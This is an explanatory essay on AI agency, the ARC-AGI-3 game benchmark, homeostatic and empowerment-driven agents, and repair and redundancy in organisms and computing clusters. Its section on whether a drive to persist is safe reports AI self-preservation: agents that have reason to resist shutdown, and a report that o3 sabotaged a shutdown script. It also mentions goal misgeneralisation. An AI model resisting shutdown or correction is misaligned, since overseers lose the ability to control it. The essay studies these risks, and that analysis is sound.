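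Jaeger could reply that her father's insistence worked only because she already had needs, and that she had needs because she was alive. He connects life with needs because, as Jonas pointed out, an organism's existence is precarious. An engineer can erase a program and reload it from a stored copy, so its existence is not precarious, and Jaeger concludes that nothing matters to it. Giving a robot an artificial need, such as keeping its battery charged, would not satisfy him, because the need would still come from the engineer.

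Jaeger's account of how the first goals arose on Earth is plausible, but it doesn't follow that goals can't arise in other ways. Flight began with animals that flapped their wings, and someone who knew only those animals might have concluded that flying requires muscles. To establish that having goals requires self-maintenance, Jaeger would need to show that the same kind of goal can't be passed on to something that doesn't maintain itself.

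### Whether evolution differs from training

Evolution sets a bacterium's preferences before the bacterium exists, much as training sets a network's parameters before anyone uses the network. In both cases, many small changes accumulate because they do well by a standard that neither the bacterium nor the network chose.

One clear difference between evolution and the training of a neural network is that nobody set evolution a target. Organisms that kept themselves alive and reproduced left descendants, and the rest didn't, so the standard was the organisms' own continuation. Engineers choose a network's training target for their own purposes, and the network would usually last just as long if it performed badly.

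Dogs show that the difference between evolution and training isn't enough to support the argument. Breeders selected retrievers for their willingness to fetch dead birds, which served the breeders' purpose but did nothing for the dogs' ancestors. Yet a retriever that begs for someone to throw a ball surely wants to fetch it. If that goal is the dog's own, then a goal can belong to an animal even though people selected for it. Jaeger can still say that the breeders were working with animals that already produced themselves and wanted things. But then he is relying entirely on self-production, and the contrast between evolution and training adds nothing.

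Training also does not simply copy the engineers' goals into the system. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a platform game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers had supplied the reward but had not intended this behaviour. Evolution similarly favoured a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and people kept the taste once sugar was cheap. So it is at least misleading to say that an algorithm's goals always come from its designers, though Jaeger could answer that a mistake in copying a goal doesn't make the result the program's own.

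### Whether an artificial system could produce itself

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. Decades ago, John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing pattern on a grid of cells, and later researchers wrote programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. Jaeger thinks imitation is not enough, for much the same reason that a simulated cell is not alive, and that an algorithm would have to make its own hardware. The obstacles he lists include the lack of a computer design that doesn't separate hardware from software, and the lack of materials flexible enough for hardware to evolve by itself. Programs can rearrange the circuits of some existing chips, but only within limits set by the chips' makers.

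These obstacles are limits of present engineering, and Jaeger mostly treats them that way. He calls artificial agency extremely unlikely and expects that general intelligence, if it is ever achieved, will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the present algorithmic approach and suggest that people might build robots from living cells. Neither paper gives a reason why only natural things could be agents.

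A fully automated industry would be an awkward case for the argument that only organisms are agents. Suppose that AI systems designed chips, robots built the factories that made the chips, and the chips ran the AI systems. Each part would exist because of the others, as in Rosen's diagram, although no single chip could repair itself. Jaeger adds that the algorithm must produce its hardware according to its own intrinsic goals. But self-production was supposed to explain where intrinsic goals come from, so requiring them first makes the test circular. Without that condition, the industry would arguably have organisational closure. Jaeger could still reject it because its software is separable from its hardware, but he would then need to explain why a system whose software can be copied cannot have intrinsic goals.

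### The dispute over computing life

In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen claimed to prove that an organism has no "largest model", meaning that no single formal description covers everything it can do. Many readers took this to mean that no computer could simulate life.

In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that the proof was wrong and that some of Rosen's central terms were badly defined. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie defended the proof the following year. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and two colleagues wrote Rosen's diagram as a computable program, in a style of programming where functions can take other functions as inputs. Organisational closure alone therefore does not put a system beyond computation.

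Roli and colleagues accept the 2009 result and defend a narrower reading of Rosen. They say that a computer can reproduce some, perhaps most, of an organism's behaviours, but that any given model will always miss others. Someone can extend the model to include a new behaviour, but the extended model will miss another. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

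The comparison weakens their conclusion about AI. They say that mathematicians still use number theory after Gödel because the statements it cannot prove rarely matter in practice. If the behaviours an algorithm cannot capture are equally rare, an algorithm could do nearly everything a person does. To support the capability claim, they would need to show that some of the missing behaviours are important, and we cannot work out from the idea of a largest model which behaviours are missing.

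Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the human brain and body form a complex system whose behaviour no mathematics can model well enough to run on a computer. They conclude that machine intelligence is impossible because they think it would need such a model. They add that machine learning works only where past data represent the future, and that a conversation can always take a turn for which no data exist. They may well be right about modelling the brain, but nobody modelled the brain to build a language model. Chatbots now hold long conversations about things their users have just invented. The chatbots make mistakes in these conversations, but the mistakes become rarer from one model to the next, so they are not good evidence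 of the barrier that the book's argument requires.

### Games without instructions

If algorithms can't handle problems that nobody has defined for them, they should do badly at games that come without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player had to find out in earlier ones.

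The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can. An AI that finishes a level in *a* moves, where a fairly good human player took *h*, scores

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

for that level, and later levels count for more. An AI that needs ten times as many moves as the person gets 1%.

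When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest score among the leading models was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People did much better, though the scoring makes the models look slightly worse than they were. A model would also get 0.5% if it finished only the first of five levels in each game and took about 3.7 times as many moves as the person.

The models' failures resembled the story of the robot and the coconut. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82 in which the player has to copy a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had learned that one action turned the container and had seen another apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%. As Roli and colleagues would expect, it had noticed the relevant properties without seeing how they could be used.

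In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had overcome this obstacle and solved all six levels of cd82. OpenAI had changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed its history when it got too long. If the company's account of its own model is right, a good part of what had looked like an inability to understand unfamiliar situations was due to the model losing earlier information.

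On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. This harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning, and in a run with that harness it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers can't use the second harness. That is a good reason to compare companies by the lower score, but it doesn't affect whether an algorithm can play these games, since Astra is an algorithm with either harness.

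Astra's notes are also relevant to the last of Jaeger's seven marks, the creation of new representations. The model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which steps to take next. Jaeger would probably call this a new combination of symbols that Astra already had, but the same could be said of most notation that people invent, including Rosen's.

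His better defence is that the games are small worlds. A designer fixed the rules and winning positions of each one, and ARC Prize itself notes that they are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. Astra also did not choose winning as its goal, though it worked out what counted as winning. The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but it instructs every model, "Your goal is to win."

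All this is true, but a person who plays the games is in the same position. At the start, the problem is as ill-defined for her as for Astra, and she too is playing because somebody asked her to. If her success shows an ability to handle unfamiliar situations, so does Astra's. The defence may also rule out every test, because any task that someone can score has a standard of success. Roli and colleagues consider the worry that nobody could tell real agency from a very good imitation, and concede that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a reason to accept it as a theory of organisms, but it isn't evidence that there is anything algorithms can't do.

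In a harder test, researchers could give an AI system a laboratory budget and several months but no task, then ask experts whether it had found a problem worth solving. Failure would support Jaeger's argument much more than a low score on a puzzle did, while success would leave him with only his claim about agency.

### Agency without the capability claim

These results do not refute the agency claim if goals of one's own must come from producing oneself. That definition picks out a real difference. A bacterium's search for food helps keep it alive, whereas nothing Astra does in a game affects whether its servers keep running. On the modest definition, however, Astra did have a goal, which was to finish the level.

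Jaeger argues that because algorithms are not agents, a general AI is extremely unlikely to escape human control and pursue aims that conflict with ours. He thinks people should worry instead about the harm that narrow AI does to human behaviour. That harm deserves attention, but his conclusion about general AI does not follow from his account of agency. Langosco's program ran past the coin without having any goal that Jaeger would recognise as its own. A more capable system could likewise pursue an aim its makers never intended, even if it were not alive.

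## Whether having something to lose makes a system more intelligent

Jaeger connects an organism's goals with the fact that it can die. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers draw a more practical conclusion from the same fact. They expect a machine would learn better, and perhaps treat others better, if it could be harmed and had to look after itself. This is a version of the capability claim, so experiments can test it.

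### Thermostats, organisms and the risk of death

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range a system needs to keep working. A thermostat does something similar for a room, but it keeps working even if the room gets cold. An animal that gets too cold stops shivering and can no longer look for shelter. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, call this vulnerability, meaning that a worse internal state makes it harder for the system to correct that state.

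Precariousness is a stronger condition than vulnerability. A precarious system ceases to exist unless it keeps acting. A mouse, for example, dies if it stops eating. A robot vacuum cleaner is vulnerable, because a low battery makes it harder to reach the charger, but it isn't precarious, because someone can recharge it and use it again after it has sat idle for a year.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas disagreed with the cyberneticists, who had described a target-seeking torpedo as having a purpose. He argued that a machine with feedback exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as its metabolism continues. He concluded that this is why things matter to the organism but not to the torpedo.

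The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for things to matter to a system, it must not only be able to perish but also detect that it is getting closer to death and act before it is too late. A bacterium that swims towards food does this in a simple way. Without this ability, he argued, a system might produce itself until something destroyed it, without ever responding to the danger.

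Jonas and Di Paolo defended a version of the agency claim. The capability claim follows from it only if we also assume that a system for which things matter will perform better than one that merely behaves as if they did.

### The proposal for machines that look after themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves. The machines would use flexible materials from soft robotics, some of which can detect damage, and would combine signals about their own condition with their other senses. Man and Damasio regard animal feelings as the mental expression of the body's condition, and they predict that these machines would have an equivalent. They also expect the machines to work better across a range of environments.

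The prediction about feelings is separate from the one about performance. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may require life, because he thinks our experiences of emotion and of being a self depend on how the brain predicts and regulates a living body. He also thinks intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. A machine could therefore outperform people at every task without experiencing anything, and its success would not be evidence against his argument.

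Damasio is also one of the ten authors of a more detailed proposal. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from two conditions of life in a physical world. An agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even the program that controls it. It can also fail irreversibly, by entering a state that none of its actions can get it out of. They call such an agent mortal, and argue as follows:

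1. A mortal agent lasts only if it avoids irreversible failure.
2. In an unpredictable world, the best way to do this over a long time is to keep many options open.
3. To keep its options open, the agent has to learn what causes what, including how its own body works, and this knowledge will still apply in new situations.
4. Other agents can add to its options or reduce them, so it will often benefit from protecting them and may come to treat them as part of itself.

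Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a proposal and a framework for testing it. They suggest simulations in which damage blurs an agent's sensors, weakens its motors or erases some of its memory. They cite other people's experiments as support but report none of their own.

The third step is doubtful as a general rule. Barnacles are as mortal as people, but an adult barnacle needs to know very little to survive, because it stays fixed to a rock and closes its shell when the tide goes out. Mortality favours intelligence only where intelligence protects an organism better than simpler defences such as a shell.

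### Reward as a return to a set point

Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer usually decides what earns a reward, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead define reward by the agent's internal state. If *H*ₜ is that state at time *t*, the drive *D*(*H*ₜ) is its distance from an ideal state, or set point. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that follows it:

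*r*ₜ = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ₊₁).

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 10 units. Recharging from 1 unit to 10 reduces the drive from 9 to 0, so it earns a reward of 9. Using one unit of a full battery earns −1.

If the robot simply added up its rewards, the intermediate terms would cancel and leave the first drive minus the last. A robot that spent a week with a nearly empty battery and recharged at the end would score as well as one that stayed charged throughout. Keramati and Gutkin therefore need discounting, which means multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is less than 1. The total is then

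Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ = *D*(*H*₀) − (1 − *γ*) Σ *γ*ᵗ*D*(*H*ₜ₊₁),

where both sums start at *t* = 0. The agent can't change its starting state, so it gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of its later drives as small as possible. Seeking reward and staying near the set point are then the same objective.

This explains why animals sometimes act before anything is wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received an alcohol injection each day after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the effect disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that followed the reward formula learned to do the same.

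A homeostatic agent differs little from an ordinary one, because the formula defines a reward like any other. A designer could write the same formula for a battery reading that had no effect on the robot, and the learning program would work the same way.

### Empowerment and a robot with a battery

A robot whose only goal is to keep its battery charged should stay on the charger if standing still uses no power. Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent that also keeps its options open, and they measure those options by empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather have even when they have no bottle to open.

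The empowerment of a state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much knowing one of these reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. If the results of actions are certain, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

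Imagine a robot on a large square grid whose sensors report only its position. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. A move uses one unit of charge, and reaching the charger refills the battery at once. Looking three steps ahead, the robot has these options:

| Situation | Cells it could end up in | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full battery, open floor | 25 | 4.64 |
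| Full battery, in a corner | 10 | 3.32 |
| One unit left, next to a charger on open floor | 13 | 3.70 |
| One unit left, charger out of reach | 5 | 2.32 |
| Empty battery, away from the charger | 1 | 0 |

In the third case, the robot can use its last unit to reach the charger and then take two more steps. Once on the charger, it can reach 25 cells in three steps, so a robot that seeks empowerment will recharge without any reward for it. If the charger is in a corner, the robot will recharge there and return to the open floor.

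The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it looks only one step ahead, it counts five cells whether it has a full battery or a single unit, so it can easily wander too far from the charger. But looking further ahead takes far more computation. With five possible actions per step, there are 125 sequences of three steps and about 95 trillion sequences of 20. An agent that plans for the distant future, as Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument requires, would have to rely on approximations.

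### What the experiments compared

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) put several kinds of agent in four simulated rooms, each with a food source. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. An agent that sought food as its reward spent most of its time near one source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much. The researchers' own agent, which sought as much variety as possible in its future actions, explored all four rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low.

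So an agent can learn to stay alive without a reward for survival, if dying would prevent it from doing what it seeks to do. But the experiment compared different goals in agents that could all starve, so it can't show whether a mortal agent learns better than one that can't die.

Man, Damasio and Neven come closer to testing that in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained a network to recognise images such as handwritten digits, and let the digits affect its learning rate, which is how strongly each example changes its parameters. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the change from the digit it had just seen. It first simulated itself on recent images at both the old and new rates, and accepted the change only if the new rate gave better accuracy.

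The researchers then made the environment unstable by swapping the labels of two digits at random, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled "nine". With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network was slightly worse. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving.

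It is doubtful that vulnerability caused this advantage. The fixed network kept its starting learning rate of 0.005 in an environment where a higher rate worked better. A program that regularly tried a higher and a lower rate and kept the best one might have done just as well, even if no digit could help or harm it. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a standard training method that adjusts the size of each change to a network's weights. In their published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the actual one. If the experiments worked this way, misreading a digit did not directly harm the network.

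Other studies compare one homeostatic design with another. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) found that rewards based on the change in drive worked best of those tested. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent with a separate learner for each need needed less experience to learn than an agent with a single learner for all of them. These results help people design homeostatic agents, but they don't show that such agents are more capable than other agents.

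### Whether self-preservation leads to care

Yoshida and Man tested whether agents that look after themselves also learn to help. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. At each step the first agent either eats or passes food to the partner. It didn't learn to share when its reward depended only on its own energy, or when it could also see how hungry the partner was. It shared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

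*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

In a larger simulation, the first agent had to carry food to its partner and judge the partner's hunger from outward signs. Both agents survived for more than 2,000 steps on average with the added term, compared with about 350 when the first agent could tell that its partner was hungry but lacked the term.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work as evidence for their account of care. It supports the idea that linking one agent's needs to another's produces helping. But the experimenters supplied that link, so the experiment doesn't show that care develops out of self-preservation.

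Another of Yoshida and Man's simulations gave the agents a selfish reason to help. Both could move around, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so an agent that let its partner starve would have nobody to rescue it. Even so, agents without the added term did not learn to help. This result may not count against the fourth step of the argument, because Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care from agents that plan much further ahead than these did. These agents multiplied the value of a reward by 0.99 for each step they had to wait, and each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. A reward 2,000 steps away would be worth about two billionths of an immediate one.

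They also cite an experiment in which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a pet that moved at random and a fence it could open or close to restrict the pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when the researchers gave no weight to variety in what happened around the agent, and almost all the time when they weighted that variety as heavily as variety in the agent's own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would have done the same for a ball that rolled about at random. In another test, agents with some weight on variety in their surroundings could be drawn to a room where they were moved around at random regardless of what they did.

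### Capable systems without needs

GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games and language models write working programs, though neither needs to keep itself running. Having something to lose is therefore not necessary for those abilities. Christov-Moore and colleagues are mainly concerned with machines that have to work for hours or days in the physical world. Robots still often fail at unfamiliar tasks there, possibly because they have nothing to lose, but poor hands or missing data could also explain those failures.

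A fair test would need three robots with the same design and the same amount of training. The first would wear out at a rate that depended on its behaviour, and would have to maintain itself. The second would have the same faults at random times and would be rewarded only for its tasks. The third would have no faults. If the first robot did best in new surroundings, that would be good evidence that a stake in its own survival had helped. If the second did equally well, the benefit would come from practising under varied conditions, which engineers can provide without giving a robot any needs.

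### Real and simulated needs

Even if Jonas is right that nothing can matter to a simulated agent, it doesn't follow that a real need would teach a machine more than a simulated need would. The needs were simulated in all of these experiments with mortal agents, and the researchers could restart the simulation after a death.

Being able to restart helps a system learn, because an agent that can die only once can't learn by trial and error which actions are fatal. Evolution gave animals warnings. Salge and colleagues point out that a burned animal moves away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out its risk of dying. A mortal robot would need similar warnings from its designers, or practice in a simulation where death was not permanent.

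One advantage of a real body is that it can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate. A robot may learn from dust in its joints or a loose cable. But it would get this experience whether or not it was programmed with the goal of preserving itself.

### Whether a drive to persist is safe

A robot that is switched off has no empowerment, just like one with an empty battery. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction.

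Leaving out such a drive does not remove the danger. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it stops running. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that o3, an OpenAI language model with no body or battery to protect, sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems.

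Set points may be safer than goals that have no upper limit. The forum post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that homeostatic control could prevent some of the problems of pure maximisation. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a robot that is already at its set point can't increase its total reward by continuing, so it loses nothing by being switched off if shutdown only ends its rewards. But a robot with a low battery would lose the reward for recharging. If its designers counted being switched off as a large deviation from the set point, even a fully charged robot would have a reason to resist.

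Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than vulnerable ones, which might accept correction because they share our priorities. But two agents with the same needs can still have conflicting interests. During a power cut, a care robot that needed electricity to survive would compete for it with a patient on a ventilator.

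## Repair, redundancy and replacement in organisms and computers

Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can fail irreversibly. Whether a failure is irreversible depends on what the agent, or somebody else, can do about it. A person who loses one kidney can usually live with the other. This is fault tolerance, because the body carries on without restoring what it lost. Repair restores what was lost or damaged, as when a broken bone mends. If a surgeon removes half of a healthy liver, the rest grows until it is about as large as the whole liver was. If both kidneys fail, a surgeon can replace one with a kidney that grew in somebody else's body.

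Replacement and regeneration are both forms of repair, but they differ in where the new part comes from. A system that regenerates makes its own parts from raw materials, while one that relies on replacement needs a supplier. Whether a repair counts as regeneration therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Bone marrow replaces dead blood cells, but the marrow belongs to the body, so the body as a whole regenerates its blood. A computing cluster can swap a failed server for a spare, but the spare comes from a factory, and the cluster can't make another.

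### Repair in the human body

Timmins (2023), in *Recognition of DNA Lesions*, estimates that the DNA in an average human cell suffers 10,000 to 100,000 lesions a day. One common lesion is the loss of a base, one of the chemical units that pair up across DNA's two strands. *Repair and regeneration across the lifespan* estimates that reactions with water remove 10,000 to 50,000 bases per cell per day. To repair the gap, one enzyme cuts the damaged strand there, another inserts the matching base, using the undamaged strand as a backup copy, and a third seals the strand. A break through both strands is harder to repair. The cell can copy the missing stretch from a duplicate of the chromosome, if it has one, or join the loose ends, which may lose some bases.

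These rates are rough. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* reports that early studies greatly overestimated how many missing bases a cell contains at any one time. The total across the body must still be enormous. An adult has about 5 trillion cells with a nucleus, according to *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging*, so Timmins's range implies at least 50 quadrillion lesions a day.

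Red blood cells have no nucleus and can't make new proteins, so the body replaces them instead of repairing them. *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis* calculates that an adult has about 25 trillion, each of which lasts about 120 days. The marrow must therefore make about 200 billion a day. *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis* attributes 65% of the body's daily cell turnover to red cells and another 18% to neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell. Together, these figures imply that the body replaces about 300 billion cells a day in total.

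Other tissues renew themselves much more slowly. *Incomplete Healing* reports that fat renews at a rate of 10% a year and skeletal muscle at 6.6%, and that people lose muscle fibres faster after 60. *There are only four basic modes of cell death* explains that neurons and heart muscle cells stop dividing at a certain age. After a heart attack, the body fills the damaged area with scar tissue, which keeps the heart wall from tearing but can't contract. After a stroke, other parts of the brain may take over some of the lost functions, but most of the dead neurons are not replaced.

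Repair is also imperfect. Timmins links unrepaired DNA damage to mutations, cancer and ageing. Maintenance therefore slows the body's decline without stopping it, and no human has lived much longer than 120 years.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give reliable answers when any of its parts might go wrong. The work began as lectures and was published in 1956. His basic method was to run three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two gave.

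Suppose each copy gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability that all three are wrong is *p*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 1%, this comes to 0.0298%, so three copies make about one thirty-fourth as many mistakes as a single copy.

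The device that counts the votes can go wrong too. If it does so with probability *ε*, the error after the vote is

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

A long calculation needs many votes, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. Von Neumann showed that if *ε* is one-sixth or more, errors accumulate until the answer is no better than a coin toss. Below one-sixth, repeated voting can hold the error steady, though never below *ε*. His method for every kind of circuit required *ε* to be below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each further step in the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would need more parts than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

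He therefore proposed a second scheme, in which a bundle of many wires carries each signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. After every operation, a restoring stage takes majority votes among small groups of wires to push the bundle back towards all on or all off. Given enough wires, this can make errors as rare as the designer likes. With parts that went wrong once in 200 operations, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered bundles that large impractical with the technology of his day but not obviously too large for a brain. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

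### Where redundancy stops helping

The formula for three copies works only if they fail independently. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that stops all three at once. The vote can't correct these shared failures, which happen 0.1% of the time. The total failure rate is then about 0.12%, four times what the formula predicts, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.1%. Shared causes are common in computing because operators buy thousands of identical machines. In the Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a bug in the storage drives' built-in software made more and more of them stop accepting new data. Using three servers with the same bug would provide little protection.

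Permanent failures are a further problem. In von Neumann's model, a part that goes wrong now will probably work next time, but a burnt-out chip stays burnt out. Suppose a part lasts *L* hours on average and is as likely to fail when it is old as when it is new. With three such parts, the first failure comes after *L*/3 hours on average, and the next after another *L*/2. At that point the majority has gone, so the trio lasts

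*L*/3 + *L*/2 = 5*L*/6.

Without repair, a system that takes a majority vote among three parts fails sooner on average than a single part. It is more reliable early on, which is enough for a short space flight but not for a machine that has to run for decades.

Fault tolerance is useful mainly because it gives somebody time to fix the fault. If three redundant parts each last *L* hours on average, and replacing a failed one takes *r* hours on average, the time until two are broken at once is roughly *L*²/(6*r*) hours. For parts that last 50,000 hours and repairs that take a day, this is about 2,000 years, compared with less than five years without repair.

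### How often large clusters fail

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that each fail once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, will have a failure every

50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5 hours.

Here a failure means anything that interrupts the job, so the accelerators don't all have to be thrown away after six years. Failures in other parts add to the total. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each network link in such a cluster failed only once in five years, the first failure would still come within half an hour.

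The 50,000-hour figure is close to what Meta observed when it trained its Llama 3 model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours and one per 51,000 GPU-hours. That run is more than two years old. Lablup, a software company, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a newer cluster in 2025. *SIGMA* (2025) reports far more frequent problems on a new type of accelerator during its first phase of use.

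| Cluster | Accelerators | Failures or interruptions | Accelerator-hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |
| *SIGMA* | Over 1,600 | 5.52 a day | 7,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming eight GPUs per server for the later Meta job. The operators counted different things, so the table is more useful for seeing the general range than for ranking the clusters. The rate may also change as a cluster grows. At the later Meta job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. Newer hardware or a larger network might explain the difference.

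Some components slow down instead of stopping. Engineers call these slowdowns gray failures, and they are harder to find because the slow part may not report an error. All the other GPUs in the job have to wait for it at every step. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs had such slowdowns and took about a third longer on average.

### Checkpoints and how often to save them

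Running three copies of a training job would triple its cost, so teams save checkpoints instead and restart from the latest one after a failure. They have to choose how often to save, because long gaps between checkpoints mean repeating a lot of work after each failure, while saving too often takes up much of the job's running time.

Suppose saving takes *s* minutes, failures come every *F* minutes on average, and the team saves every *T* minutes. Saving takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes *T*/2 minutes, or a fraction *T*/2*F* of the time. The total loss is

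*s*/*T* + *T*/2*F*,

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*sF*).

John Young published this rule in 1974. It is an approximation that works when saving takes much less time than the gap between failures. If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes and the loss is about 11%. If failures come every half hour, the best interval falls to just under 8 minutes and the loss rises to 26%. A five-second save would cut that loss to about 7%.

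These figures leave out restart time. *Leto* calculates that on 131,072 GPUs, with a failure about every 14 minutes, a recovery time of 88 seconds would use up 10.6% of the time. The system is designed to avoid going back to a checkpoint. A program on each server keeps the model's current state in memory, separately from the training process, while a second training process waits in reserve. If the active process crashes but the hardware still works, the reserve process continues from where it stopped. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing methods.

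Such a system combines fault tolerance and repair when it handles memory faults. GPU memory stores extra bits that let it correct a single wrong bit, but it can detect some larger errors without being able to correct them. When that happens, the GPU's control software permanently stops using the affected block of memory. *Leto* then reconstructs the lost data from the surviving data and some additional numbers that it keeps elsewhere, much as one can work out a missing price on a bill from the other prices and the total.

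### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running and give wrong results without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that it usually comes from defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough stress. A checkpoint doesn't protect against this if the team saves it after the corruption occurs, because it will contain the wrong numbers.

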